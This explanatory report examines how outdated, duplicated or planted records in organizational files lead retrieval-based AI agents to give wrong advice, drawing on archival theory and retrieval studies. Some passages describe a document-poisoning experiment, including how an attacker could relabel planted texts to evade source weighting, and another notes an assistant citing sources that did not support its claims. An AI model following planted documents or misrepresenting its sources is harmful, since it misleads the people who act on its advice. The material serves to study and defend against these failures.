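# How flaws in an organization's records propagate into AI agents' recommendations

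## How an AI agent reads an organization's records

Organizations increasingly ask AI systems for advice based on their own files, such as whether a purchase needs approval, what a sales team promised a customer, or how staff handled a similar complaint last year. The system searches policies, emails, support tickets, case files and meeting minutes, and bases its recommendation on what it finds. If those files are out of date, contradict one another, favor one side or leave something out, the recommendation can have the same flaw, and people who act on it may then repeat the error in new files. Researchers in archival science have long studied what makes a record trustworthy and which records to keep. Language model researchers have more recently begun to measure what these systems do when the text they retrieve is wrong.

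### Records, agents and retrieval

A record is a document or data item that an organization makes or receives in the course of its work and keeps as evidence of that work. This definition closely follows the international standard for records management, ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), which distinguishes records from other information by their role as evidence and their reliance on metadata, the data about a record that preserves its context. Some archivists reserve the word for the official or final copy and treat drafts and duplicates as mere documents, according to InterPARES Trust's *record [English]*, a glossary entry from a research project on digital records. United States federal law also excludes extra copies that an agency keeps only for convenience. This report uses the broad definition because a search index usually holds a policy along with its drafts and copies,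 and can return any of them.

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task in several steps, during which it searches, uses tools and sometimes stores notes. (In records management, an "agent" is the person, team or organization that creates or manages a record, although ISO allows that software can count too.) Most agents that advise organizations rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds passages in a collection and gives them to a language model to answer from. When someone asks a question, RAG supplies information that the model's training would not normally have covered, such as one company's purchasing rules.

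Take an invented company with four records about purchasing:

| Record | What it is | Rule it contains |
|---|---|---|
| A | Purchasing policy, 2022 | One supplier's quote is enough up to 10,000 |
| B | Purchasing policy, 2025 | Lowers that limit to 5,000 |
| C | Onboarding guide | A copy of A's rule |
| D | Chat thread | A copy of A's rule |

An employee asks the company's AI purchasing agent whether one quote is enough for a purchase of 8,000. One quote is not enough, because B replaced A. But nobody has marked A as replaced or corrected the copies, so three of the four records support the wrong answer.

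### From documents to an answer

Müller, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Challenges in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, interviewed 16 practitioners at two large IT service companies and organized the interviews around four steps: extraction, transformation, search and generation. Extraction means collecting files from the systems that store them.

In the transformation step, software cuts each document into chunks, short passages that it can index and retrieve separately. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) describes a working system for questions about human resources, procurement and travel. Its chunks are 512 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each repeats the last 64 tokens of the previous chunk. This overlap usually keeps a short sentence at a boundary whole in at least one chunk, but a chunk can still lose the heading or date needed to understand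 it.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents a direction in a space of many dimensions. The procurement system uses 768 dimensions. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) explains that developers train such models on questions and passages, pulling a question's vector toward those of passages with a similar meaning and pushing it away from the rest. As a result, the vectors of texts about the same thing point in roughly the same direction.

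When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the search compares it with the stored chunks. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector **A** and a chunk vector **B**, it is

cos(θ) = (**A** · **B**) / (‖**A**‖ ‖**B**‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors makes the score depend only on their directions. In two dimensions, a question at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A chunk at (8, 6), twice as long in the same direction as the first chunk, also scores 0.96. A chunk at (−4, 3), at right angles to the question, scores 0.

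The search keeps the k chunks with the highest scores, where k is often five or ten. Many systems add a keyword search, which favors exact word matches, and then a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate together and reorders the shortlist. The software puts the remaining chunks in the language model's context (the text the model can take in at once), along with its instructions and the question, and the model writes an answer from them. In this single-pass design, the model never receives chunks ranked below k. If k is three and records A, C and D outrank B, the context contains three statements of an expired rule and no sign that another rule exists.

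Because each step works on the output of the previous one, early flaws carry into later steps. In the interviews, Müller and colleagues coded 73 separate challenges at extraction, against 15 to 24 at each later step. These figures count what practitioners brought up, not how often each problem occurs, but they do suggest that practitioners see the trouble starting at extraction.

An agent replaces the single pass with a loop. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Microsoft built on top of its existing company search. In each round, the language model receives the conversation so far and either requests a tool or writes its final answer. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and begins another round, up to a default limit of 15 rounds. The model has four tools. *Search* returns up to ten results per query, each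 with a snippet, title, file name and file type. *Find* looks for given words inside one document, and *open* returns up to 1,800 lines of it. *Summarize* condenses the conversation when it approaches the context limit. Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next.

The loop finds much more than a single search does. On BRIGHT, a set of hard questions over long web pages, recall at the first rank rose from 8.4% with a single search to 49.6% with the loop and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using an average of four to five tool calls. On FinanceBench, which asks about company filings, the loop with a smaller model answered 92% of questions correctly, against 94% when the researchers gave that model the right pages. But each FinanceBench question concerns a single filing, so the result doesn't show what the loop does with two versions of one rule. A purchasing agent that sees a file titled "Purchasing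 policy 2025" among its results can open it and correct itself, but only if it keeps looking after finding a clear answer in record A. The loop used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search on BRIGHT, and Suresh and colleagues recommend sending simple questions to ordinary single-pass RAG. The question about 8,000 looks very simple, so it might be sent there, and the agent would then have no chance to keep looking.

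### What similarity measures

Cosine similarity reflects a passage's subject and wording, but not whether the passage is true, whether it still applies, or whether its author had the authority to issue it.

Wu and colleagues directly tested whether retrieval models can tell true statements from false ones. They gave the models a factual opening sentence and four continuations, one correct and three with a single altered detail. Retrievers typically chose the correct one 25–35% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The general language models they were built from scored 60–70%. When the researchers reworded the correct continuations to share less with the opening, accuracy on questions that two of the retrievers had previously got right fell to around 30%. The retriever's choices matter even though judging truth is the language model's job, because the language model can judge only the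 passages that reach it.

The purchasing case depends on numbers, which embeddings capture badly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) paired questions such as who owns over 15% of a company with two answers that differed only in the figure, 20% or 5%. Across 13 embedding models, the correct answer scored higher 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. For four-digit whole numbers, the models did no better than chance. On that evidence, the difference between a limit of 5,000 and a limit of 10,000 would probably do very little to separate B from A in the ranking.

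Ranking by similarity also does a poor job of separating current documents from outdated ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions score almost identically against the question. In a construction example from *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026), documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024 all match a question about the grade of concrete for a station, but only the last is in force. A model that receives all three passages with their dates may still identify the current one, so the paper's claim that a wrong or conflicting answer is practically guaranteed seems too strong. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (Grofsky, 2025) found that ranking by cosine similarity alone never brought the newest relevant item into the top ten. Adding a bonus for recent items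 raised the score from 0 to 0.60 on descriptions of software vulnerabilities, but the right size of the bonus varied between collections. The bonus also rewards recency rather than validity, so a chat message from last week that repeats A's rule would receive it too.

The remaining gap is authority. A clinical guideline and a machine-written post on the same topic can have nearly the same vector, so ranking by similarity cannot tell them apart, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) observe in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) treat authority as a property of the source, independent of any one document's contents. They asked five language models to rate the authority of websites and found that adding text from the page usually made the ratings worse, which is consistent with the idea that authority can't be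 judged from the text. Filtering sources by authority did improve answers on their 120 test questions. However, they measured authority by the links between websites, and a company's files have no obvious equivalent. Record B outranks an onboarding guide because of who issued it and under what mandate, and that information is stored in metadata, if anywhere.

### What internal collections look like

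These problems matter more because the right record inside a company tends to be surrounded by many others. Real company files are confidential, so for *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic collection of 511,962 documents for a fictional firm, Redwood Inference. Language models wrote the core documents from a shared company overview, a staff directory and detailed project plans, so a ticket and a meeting transcript can refer to the same decision. They wrote most of the collection through a cheaper process that connected the documents more loosely.

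Chat and email make up about 80% of the benchmark's documents, with 285,605 from Slack and 121,390 from Gmail. The wiki, where one would look for settled policy, contributes 5,189, or 1%. Yet wiki pages were among the required sources for 24% of the questions that have required sources. The builders chose these proportions to imitate real firms. If real firms do look like this, the documents that settle a question are far outnumbered by messages discussing it.

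The builders then deliberately damaged the collection. They moved 5% of the documents to random places within the same system and another 3% to wrong but plausible folders, as a hurried employee might. They also added near-duplicates with particular facts changed, sometimes in a different system. For example, a chat thread might give a newer figure than the customer database. The builders chose the 5% and 3% rates, so they aren't evidence of how untidy real companies' records are. Of the 500 test questions, 20 require noticing that one document supersedes another, and 20 have no answer in the collection.

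To measure crowding, Sun and colleagues sampled 1,000 documents and averaged each one's cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbors. The average was 0.83, the same as for files from Onyx, the AI software company behind the benchmark, and higher than the 0.69 for a collection of web pages. Other documents in an internal collection therefore closely resemble the right one, which makes it hard for a search to tell them apart. With ten documents retrieved per question, vector search found 46.0% of the required documents and keyword search found 68.4%. Sun and colleagues suspect that embedding models, which are trained mostly on public text, have had too little exposure to project code names and internal jargon. Both methods also found a smaller share of the required documents as the collection grew from 5,000 documents to its full size.

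It is uncertain how far this generalizes. The synthetic documents were checked against real ones from only one company, Onyx, which also built the benchmark. They are more alike across topics than Onyx's own files (0.50 against 0.36), and the synthetic chat threads stay on topic more than real ones do. However, the synthetic and real data agree on the density of near neighbors, which is the feature that matters most for a case like A to D.

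### Four causes of a wrong answer

Suppose the purchasing agent replies that one quote is enough for a purchase of 8,000. It may have retrieved A, C and D and reported their rule exactly. If so, its citations will be accurate, and the error is in the records. A better language model might not help, but withdrawing A and correcting the copies would.

The model can also invent a claim that none of the retrieved records supports, for instance that a manager may waive B's limit. *EvidenT* (2026) reports that during a month-long pilot of a company assistant, some responses contained claims that did not match the sources they cited. But models do not always invent an answer when evidence is missing. On the 20 unanswerable questions in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, GPT-5.4 recognized every time that the information was missing, with each of three search methods. This is a small test, but it is evidence against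 attributing every wrong answer to invention.

Sometimes the right record exists and is correct, but the agent's search doesn't retrieve it. In *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (2026), a basic vector search returned irrelevant passages for a question about infectious disease reporting laws, and the answer scored zero for both faithfulness to the sources and relevance. Adding a reranker raised the faithfulness score to 0.80 without any correction to the documents.

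Someone may also have planted a false document. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon put 10 misleading medical texts into a collection of 120, and ranking by similarity brought at least one into the top five for 9 of 10 questions. They then multiplied each text's score by a weight for its type of source. This cut the average share of planted texts only from 32% to 28%, and an attacker could escape the penalty by giving a text a more respectable label. The test was tiny, and the researchers wrote the false texts to match the questions, as a real attacker would. A planted document reaches the model by the same route as a forgotten one, but an attacker can adapt it to the ranking.

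These causes overlap in practice. If B ranks fourth and the system passes on only three chunks, the search fails to deliver the right record because nobody removed the old rule and its copies. Fixing either the search or the records would change the answer, so both are causes. Practitioners told Müller and colleagues that outdated data can persist in a vector database even after someone has updated the source document. An overseer at the invented company might then open the policy folder, find only record B, and conclude that the model made up the limit of 10,000, when the agent had retrieved it from a leftover chunk of A.

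## What makes a record trustworthy

Record A, the 2022 purchasing policy, is genuine, and its limit of 10,000 was correct for three years, but it is the wrong basis for an answer about a purchase of 8,000 today. Archivists have terms for this problem because they treat trustworthiness as several separate qualities. They have also argued for a century about what a reader may infer from a record, and much of that argument applies to software that reads records in pieces.

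### Reliability, accuracy and authenticity

Many current definitions come from InterPARES, an international research project on keeping digital records trustworthy, which the archival scholar Luciana Duranti of the University of British Columbia leads. Duranti (2007), in *The Reliability, Accuracy and Authenticity of Digital Records*, defines three qualities:

- **Reliability** is the trustworthiness of a record as a statement of fact. It depends on the author's competence and on the controls over the record's creation.
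- **Accuracy** is the correctness and precision of the content. It depends on the author's competence and on the controls over how people record and transmit the content.
- **Authenticity** means that the record is what it purports to be and that nobody has tampered with it or corrupted it. It depends on the record's identity (its author, dates, subject and other distinguishing attributes) and on its integrity.

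ISO's standard instead lists authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. It includes accuracy under reliability, since a reliable record must give a full and accurate account of the facts it attests to. People must also be able to depend on the record in later transactions. The Digital Preservation Coalition describes integrity as meaning that the record is complete and unaltered, with any authorized additions marked and traceable.

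Suppose the finance director approved record A through the usual procedure. It then meets all the InterPARES definitions, because a competent person issued it under proper controls, it correctly gives the limit the company chose in 2022, and the file is the one the company issued. It fails only ISO's second condition. A did not change in 2025, but since then a buyer who depended on it would break the current rule.

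Records can also have other combinations of these qualities. If the director had signed a version with 10,000 mistyped as 1,000, the policy would be authentic and properly made but inaccurate. A forged copy of record B with the right figure would be accurate but not authentic.

Duranti (1995), in *Reliability and Authenticity*, argues that a record's reliability depends only on the completeness of its form and the degree of control over its creation. The form usually needs a date and a signature, which tie a responsible person to the content. She compares a manager's signed memo, routed through the records office, with one the manager emails directly to an employee. Both are originals, but the employee can safely act on the first and should verify the second. She considers a bare transcription, without a date or the copyist's attestation, highly unreliable. A copy can be more reliable than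 its original, as when officials in Roman municipalities transcribed private agreements into public registers under a set procedure. The copies in C and D were made without such a procedure. They show that some employees believed in the 10,000 limit, but they are hardly independent evidence for it, however many such copies a search returns.

Proving that a record is authentic doesn't make it more reliable. A time stamp on D can show when an employee sent the message, but not whether that employee knew the purchasing rules. Duranti complained in the same article that electronic systems had produced "the sloppiest records creation ever in the history of record making". This was her impression, and she offered no measurements. But the chat and email that dominate Sun and colleagues' simulated company collection are mostly the kind of loosely controlled record she had in mind.

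### Provenance, original order and the archival bond

Archival provenance covers who created or received a record, in what activity, and who has held it since. The oldest rule based on it is *respect des fonds*, which requires archivists to keep all the records from one body (its *fonds*) together and separate from anyone else's. Natalis de Wailly, an official at the French national archives, set it out in a government circular in 1841, although there is evidence of the practice in Naples some thirty years earlier. French archivists still rearranged papers by subject or year within each *fonds*, but in 1881 the Prussian state archives adopted a further principle, original order, under which archivists also preserve the office's own arrangement. A Dutch manual of 1898 made both principles widely influential.

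The arrangement of records carries information. For example, only the folder a supplier's letter is filed in shows whether the letter belongs to a rejected bid or a signed contract.

Archivists call the link between a record and the others from the same activity the archival bond. Duranti and Guercio (1997), in *Research Issues in Archival Bond*, hold that this link turns a document into a record. In a related article that InterPARES Trust quotes, Duranti adds that the bond forms when someone sets a document aside in the creator's files. Identical documents therefore become distinct records once each has its own place. The sentence about 10,000 in record A belongs with the approval of the policy and its later revision, while the same sentence in record C belongs with material for new staff. Indexing software that removes duplicate passages would treat the two as one and might keep only the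 one from the onboarding guide.

These principles fit some organizations better than others. T. R. Schellenberg, an influential American archivist, pointed out that the principle of original order came from countries where registrars filed papers systematically before the archive received them. By the 1960s many collections arrived with no coherent order, and a shared drive or chat system has no registrar. The idea of a single creator has also weakened. *Provenance in the Archives* (Michetti, 2018) describes how archivists have moved over about fifty years from linking each record with one creator to describing a network of relationships. The archival bond has lasted better. *Many-to-many* (Valacchi, 2026) still treats it as foundational while examining how it changes in digital archives.

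### Jenkinson's argument that records are impartial

The best-known argument for trusting records comes from Hilary Jenkinson, who joined the Public Record Office in London in 1906 and began by arranging the papers of the medieval Exchequer, the department that handled royal revenue. Eastwood (2004), in *Jenkinson's Writings on Some Enduring Archival Themes*, describes how this work convinced him that nobody could understand such documents without knowing the procedures of the office that produced them. Jenkinson's *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), which the Carnegie Endowment commissioned out of concern for the records of the First World War, made a general theory of archives out of such experience. Hohmann (2016), in *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness*, reconstructs his reasoning about impartiality, which comes to this:

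1. Offices produce records as a by-product of routine work.
2. Routine work aims at completing the transaction at hand and has no agenda beyond that.
3. The resulting records therefore have no agenda beyond the transaction either.
4. So their authors did not write them to sway people who would consult them later with other questions. This is what Jenkinson means by "impartial".
5. Impartial records can therefore give later readers evidence about the circumstances of their creation that documents written for posterity cannot.

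Hohmann stresses that a record's impartiality does not imply that the record or its author is trustworthy. For example, a salesperson's email might falsely promise a customer delivery by March. The email would still be impartial in Jenkinson's sense, because the salesperson was trying to close a sale, not to mislead someone who would search the company's files years later. The law of evidence relies on a similar idea. Duranti and Guercio note that courts do not admit a document that someone created solely to serve as evidence, unless the law required that person to create it.

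Premise 2 looks like the weak one. People write minutes, incident reports and performance reviews knowing that an auditor, a court or a senior manager may read them, so protecting themselves can become part of the routine. The Canadian archivist Terry Cook, whom Hohmann quotes, thought Jenkinson's faith in documents belonged to a more trusting age, to which "our world of lying presidents and corrupt commissars" would have been foreign. W. Kaye Lamb objected that government departments do not keep their records in a controlled and orderly way. Hohmann answers that Jenkinson never claimed they did, since a messy file is still a genuine record of what an office decided. That seems right, but it defends the file only as evidence of how the office behaved, and someone who wants to know the office's rules may learn very little from it.

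A different objection concerns premise 1 and whether an office's routine explains its records at all. *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021) explains the records continuum, a model that treats creating, capturing, organizing and "pluralizing" records (making them available to wider society) as processes that influence one another rather than stages in a life cycle. Social expectations affect what an office writes down. A complaints form with no field for staff conduct will produce few records about conduct, however impartially employees fill in the form. On this view, an account of a record's provenance has to include the norms around the office as well as the office itself. The model also implies that using a record for a new purpose can give it a new meaning, as when an agent uses a policy from 2022 to approve a purchase today.

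A weaker version of Jenkinson's argument holds. Whoever wrote a record usually did not have the later reader's question in mind, so any slant in it is likely to follow the interests at stake in the original transaction. A reader who knows what the transaction was can allow for that. *Trusted Data Forever* (Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the InterPARES project, goes further and argues that records are "inherently trustworthy" because they are by-products of activity, related to one another, impartial toward future researchers' questions and authentic. But this doesn't follow if trustworthy means that the content is true. A department that routinely understates its delays will produce reports that meet all four conditions and mislead anyone who believes the figures.

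### From evidence of an act to a present fact

A record is evidence that someone said or did something. Its content may not be true today, but an agent can easily assume that it is.

Duranti and Guercio point out that evidence in law is a relationship between a fact that someone wants to prove and the fact that proves it. Record A is therefore strong evidence that the company set a limit of 10,000 in 2022, but weak evidence that one quote is enough for 8,000 today. To reach the second conclusion, a reader also has to assume that whoever issued A had authority over this purchase, that the rule covers purchases of this kind, and that nothing has replaced it since. The last assumption is false, but a reader could not have learned this from A, because B did not exist when the company issued A.

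An experienced buyer checks these assumptions or already knows the answer. A language model in a RAG system has to answer from the passages it receives, and people normally write policies in the present tense. "One supplier's quote is enough up to 10,000" reads the same today as it did in 2022. Having to rely on such passages encourages the model to treat the rule as current, although a model that also sees a date and a title may well be more careful.

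Records also differ in what they do. In her 2007 account of the three qualities, Duranti separates legal records, some of which create a fact, from narrative records, such as most emails, which only communicate. A signed contract is a clear example of the first kind. In the invented company, the approval of B similarly makes 5,000 the limit. The chat thread D only mentions a limit, and no chat message could have changed it. But a policy and a chat message can contain the same sentence, so an agent can't tell from the sentence alone whether it sets a rule or only mentions one.

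### What a chunk leaves behind

Since a record, in ISO's terms, includes its metadata, a chunk with nothing but text in it is only part of one. What goes missing depends on how a system cuts and indexes its documents, but these are common losses:

| What the chunk can lose | Where a reader would have found it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Author and authority | Signature block, system metadata | A colleague's guess looks like a policy |
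| Date and status | Title page, version field | A draft or expired rule looks current |
| Purpose | Covering note, document type | A training example looks like a rule |
| The rest of the file | Folder, links, later replies | A correction two messages later never reaches the model |

Duranti and Guercio write that archivists have always rejected picking out single items for preservation, because it destroys the archival bond and so the remaining records *as records*. A search that returns the ten best chunks picks out even smaller pieces, though it leaves the originals in place. An agent that can open the whole document, like the one Microsoft built, can recover a title page or a date, but not a relationship that nobody wrote down. Duranti lists the existence and location of duplicates outside the system among the metadata that are evidence of integrity. If the company had kept that information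 for record A, whoever issued B could have found the copy in the onboarding guide and corrected it.

In 1997, Duranti and Guercio's research team at the University of British Columbia proposed tying a digital record's components together in a "record profile", an annotation that stays attached for as long as the record exists. Some retrieval systems now do something that looks similar, adding metadata to each chunk of text before the embedding model processes it. *A Systematic Framework for Enterprise Knowledge Retrieval* (Mishra, Yeole and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 questions on about 6,300 pages of manuals for an Amazon cloud storage service. GPT-4o labeled each chunk with its content type, keywords, technical categories, a short summary and questions it might answer.

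The study tested every combination of three ways of cutting documents into chunks and three ways of embedding the chunks. Fixed-length chunking cuts every 1,024 tokens, recursive chunking prefers paragraph and sentence boundaries, and semantic chunking cuts where the similarity between neighboring sentences drops. The embeddings used the text alone, the text with the metadata written in front of it, or a blend of a text vector (90%) and a separate metadata vector (10%). The table gives each combination's NDCG over the top ten results, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages come first.

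| Chunking | Text alone | Metadata in front | Blended vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length | 0.669 | 0.813 | 0.687 |
| Recursive | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.695 |
| Semantic | 0.730 | 0.699 | 0.617 |

Putting metadata in front of fixed-length chunks helped a lot. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the labels influenced these chunks evenly because they were all the same size. But metadata improved the ranking in only three of the six comparisons with text alone, which does not fit the paper's summary that enriched approaches "consistently outperform" the baseline. On semantic chunks, full metadata scored 0.699 both in these comparisons and in a separate test, but text alone scored 0.730 in the former and 0.615 in the latter, so whether metadata helped depends on the baseline. The retriever that put metadata in front also used automatic intent detection to enhance the questions, which may account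 for some of its gain. The study used a reranking model to determine which passages were relevant and had no human judgments to check the results against.

A larger difficulty in applying this result to trustworthiness is that GPT-4o derived its labels from the documents' own text, so they mostly describe what a passage is about. Such a label could mark record A as a purchasing procedure, but it could not show that the finance department replaced it in 2025. The metadata that archivists care about mostly comes from outside the text. Grofsky's bonus for recent items and the source weights that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried are closer to this kind of metadata, but their results were mixed. None of these experiments restored a record's author, approval status and links to its file together, so how much that would help an agent is still a guess.

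Metadata can help in two places, when documents are ranked and when the language model reads them. A note on an old policy reading "replaced by the 2025 policy" might not change the old policy's search ranking. But if someone at the company has written the note and it is included with the retrieved text, the language model can read it, which gives an agent a reason to look for the 2025 policy.

### Trustworthy sources and trustworthy answers

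Archivists and AI researchers often mean different things when they call information trustworthy, starting with what they are describing. Frontoni and colleagues explain that archivists talk about records, and use "data" for the smallest meaningful units of information within a record. AI specialists use "data" for arrangements of information of any size, whether or not they are facts. A chunk therefore counts as data to an AI specialist even when a reader can no longer tell what record it came from.

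Retrieval researchers usually check whether a passage is relevant to the question and whether the answer is faithful to the passage, while archivists ask how a record came into being and what has happened to it since. Record A is reliable, accurate and authentic by the InterPARES definitions, and if the purchasing agent repeats A's rule exactly, its answer passes both retrieval tests. The advice is still wrong because the rule no longer applies, which none of these tests would detect.

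Even within InterPARES, definitions of accuracy differ. In 2007, Duranti defined it as the correctness and precision of the content, but Frontoni and colleagues later defined accurate data as "unchanged and unchangeable". By the later definition, a wrong figure is accurate as long as nobody alters it. That definition suits an archive, whose job is to pass records on intact, but it is little use to someone deciding whether to act on the figure.

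The project's current phase, which runs from 2021 to 2026, tries to bring archival ideas into the design of AI systems. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, recommends keeping "paradata", which is information about the tools and procedures used to create or process a record and the people who used them. Paradata should also show the setting in which a tool was used and the effect it had. She separates this from explainable AI, which concerns why a tool produced a particular output from its inputs. She adds that existing legal frameworks do not treat an AI system as the author responsible for its actions. This is a problem for the InterPARES definition of reliability, which depends partly on the author's competence. If the purchasing agent files a note that one quote was enough for 8,000, the company can prove exactly when the agent wrote it, but it's unclear whose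 competence a later reader should assess.

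## Records that are out of date

A record is stale if its content was once correct but no longer applies. Record A, the purchasing policy from 2022, became stale on the day record B took effect, and would have done so even if the company had issued it only a week earlier. Older records are more likely to be stale because there has been more time to replace them, but whether a record is stale depends on its validity interval, the period in which its content applies, and on the date that the question is about.

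### Validity and age

Suppose A took effect on January 1, 2022 and B on March 1, 2025. The validity interval of A, written I_A, then runs from January 1, 2022 through February 28, 2025, while I_B starts on March 1, 2025 and has no end yet. A reader can rely on A for a question about date t only if t ∈ I_A, which means that t falls inside the interval. Three cases show how this differs from looking at a record's age:

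| Question | Record | Does the record apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a contract need two signatures today? | A policy from 2009 that nobody has replaced | Yes |
| What is the hotel limit today? | A notice from last month, which another notice replaced last week | No |
| Was one quote enough for a purchase of 8,000 in 2023? | Record A | Yes, and so one quote was enough |

An agent that ignored everything more than two years old would wrongly drop the policy on signatures, keep the replaced notice on hotels and miss record A. An agent that preferred the newest matching record would get the hotel limit right but give an auditor the wrong answer about 2023.

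*FINSKILLOPS* (2026) describes a case similar to the auditor's, in a system that answers questions about US company filings. For a question about fiscal year 2025, the search returned both that year's disclosure and later news about export controls, and the system answered from the later news. Its developers responded by adding a rule to prefer evidence from the period in the question and to send the case for review if later events would change the answer.

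Most policies include an issue date, but few include an end date. When one policy replaces another, an agent has to learn the old policy's end date from the new policy, from a list of replacements, or from a note that someone later added to the old one.

### One outdated document against a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often an outdated document makes a language model abandon a correct answer. They collected 317 reversals of official guidance and checked them against dated sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platforms' policies. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended four decades of courts deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws. Each reversal comes with a question, the current answer, the old answer and a document supporting each answer. Each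 document is only one line long and gives a year and a recommendation.

There is good reason to give a model documents on such subjects. Without documents, the 12 models in the study answered 88–100% of questions correctly when the medical guidance had changed years before their training, but only 61–90% when it had changed recently.

To measure the harm from an outdated document, the researchers first found the questions that a model answered correctly alone. They then asked those questions again with the outdated document in the context. The poisoning rate is

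P = (1 / |E|) Σ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ*], summed over every question i in E

E is the set of questions that the model answered correctly without a document, and |E| is the number of questions in that set. For question i, ŷᵢ is the model's answer after reading the outdated document, and yᵢ* is the current answer. The bracket equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If a model answers 50 questions correctly without a document and then gets 15 of them wrong after reading the outdated documents, its poisoning rate is 15/50, or 30%.

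On the medical questions, one outdated document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, both small open models, even without an instruction to trust it. When the researchers added an instruction to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. A company that wants its agent to apply company policy over general knowledge might well give a similar instruction, so the higher rates may better reflect its situation.

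With the instruction, the rates varied a lot between subjects:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The larger models were not consistently safer. Of these subjects, platform policies are the most like a company's internal rules, because an organization issues them and can change them at will. On platform policies, an outdated document without the instruction overturned 41% of the small Qwen model's correct answers and 15% of the small Llama model's.

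The same tendency to follow documents helps when the documents are current. Six open models received current medical documents and an instruction to follow them. The documents corrected 97–100% of the answers the models had got wrong alone, and made no correct answer wrong. Because this test included the instruction, its results are comparable with the medical column of the table, not with the 30% and 37%. Even in that comparison, the models followed current documents more often than outdated ones, perhaps because the current documents usually agreed with what the models had learned in training.

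Ahmed and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, a much stronger model from April 2026. On its own, it answered 92–100% of the questions correctly, but outdated documents overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). They overturned 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper does not specify the prompt for this test, but its general description of the procedure suggests that the prompt included the instruction to follow the document. If so, GPT-5.5 was largely doing what it was told, and the result does not show that it would trust an outdated document without that instruction.

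These rates are hard to apply to a company's records. Most of the models are old, and a one-line document has no title page, version history or surrounding file that might warn a reader. The questions also concern public knowledge, and P counts only answers that the model already knew. No model has learned the invented company's purchasing limit in training, so E would be empty and P would be undefined. A model given only record A has no earlier answer for A to overturn, and will probably repeat the limit of 10,000. If B is also in the context, the model can compare the two, which the poisoning test did not allow.

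### Dates and stated end dates

In the poisoning test, the outdated and current documents recommend different things, so a model may favor one because of what it recommends. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues ran a second test in which they kept the document fixed and changed only the date of the question. For the purchasing company, the equivalent would be to show record A to a model and ask about a purchase in June 2023, then show it the same text and ask about June 2026.

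The test used 50 reversals for which official sources gave a clear end date. The model had to choose between the old answer and the current one. The researchers calculated

G = R(valid) − R(stale)

where R is the share of questions on which the model chose the old answer, either while the document was valid or after it had become stale. A model that always switches at the right time has a G of 1, and a model that ignores the date has a G of 0. In one version of the prompt, the model saw only the document's date and the question's date. In the other versions, a sentence or a small table also gave the date on which the guidance stopped applying.

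| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Ahmed and colleagues correctly conclude that large models can use information about validity but do not reliably infer it from dates. Models may do worse with dates largely because a document's date doesn't show whether its guidance still applies. If a document is from 2022 and the question is about 2026, the guidance may or may not have changed in between. A model can know only if it learned about the change in training, which is possible for medical guidance but not for one company's purchasing rule. If the prompt says when the guidance stops applying, the model only has to compare two dates.

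Their study of the models' internal workings fits this explanation. They copied the internal activity that the question's date produced in the "valid" prompt into the "stale" prompt. In Qwen2.5-72B, this shifted the model's preference between the answers by 23.08 logits (units of the raw scores a model gives to possible outputs), almost exactly as much as changing the date itself. Copying the activity at the document's date shifted it by only 0.04 logits. Some of the model components responsible also took part in ordinary date comparisons and in checking numbers against a threshold.

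A model's own labeling of documents as outdated offers less protection. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to label the medical documents, it labeled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When instructed in a separate prompt to follow the document, it still gave wrong answers to 35 of 53 questions that it could answer correctly without the document.

These results suggest that the purchasing company would do better to add a note to record A reading "replaced on March 1, 2025" than to rely on A's issue date. They also suggest that the note would help a large model more than a small one.

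### Gaps in the list of replacements

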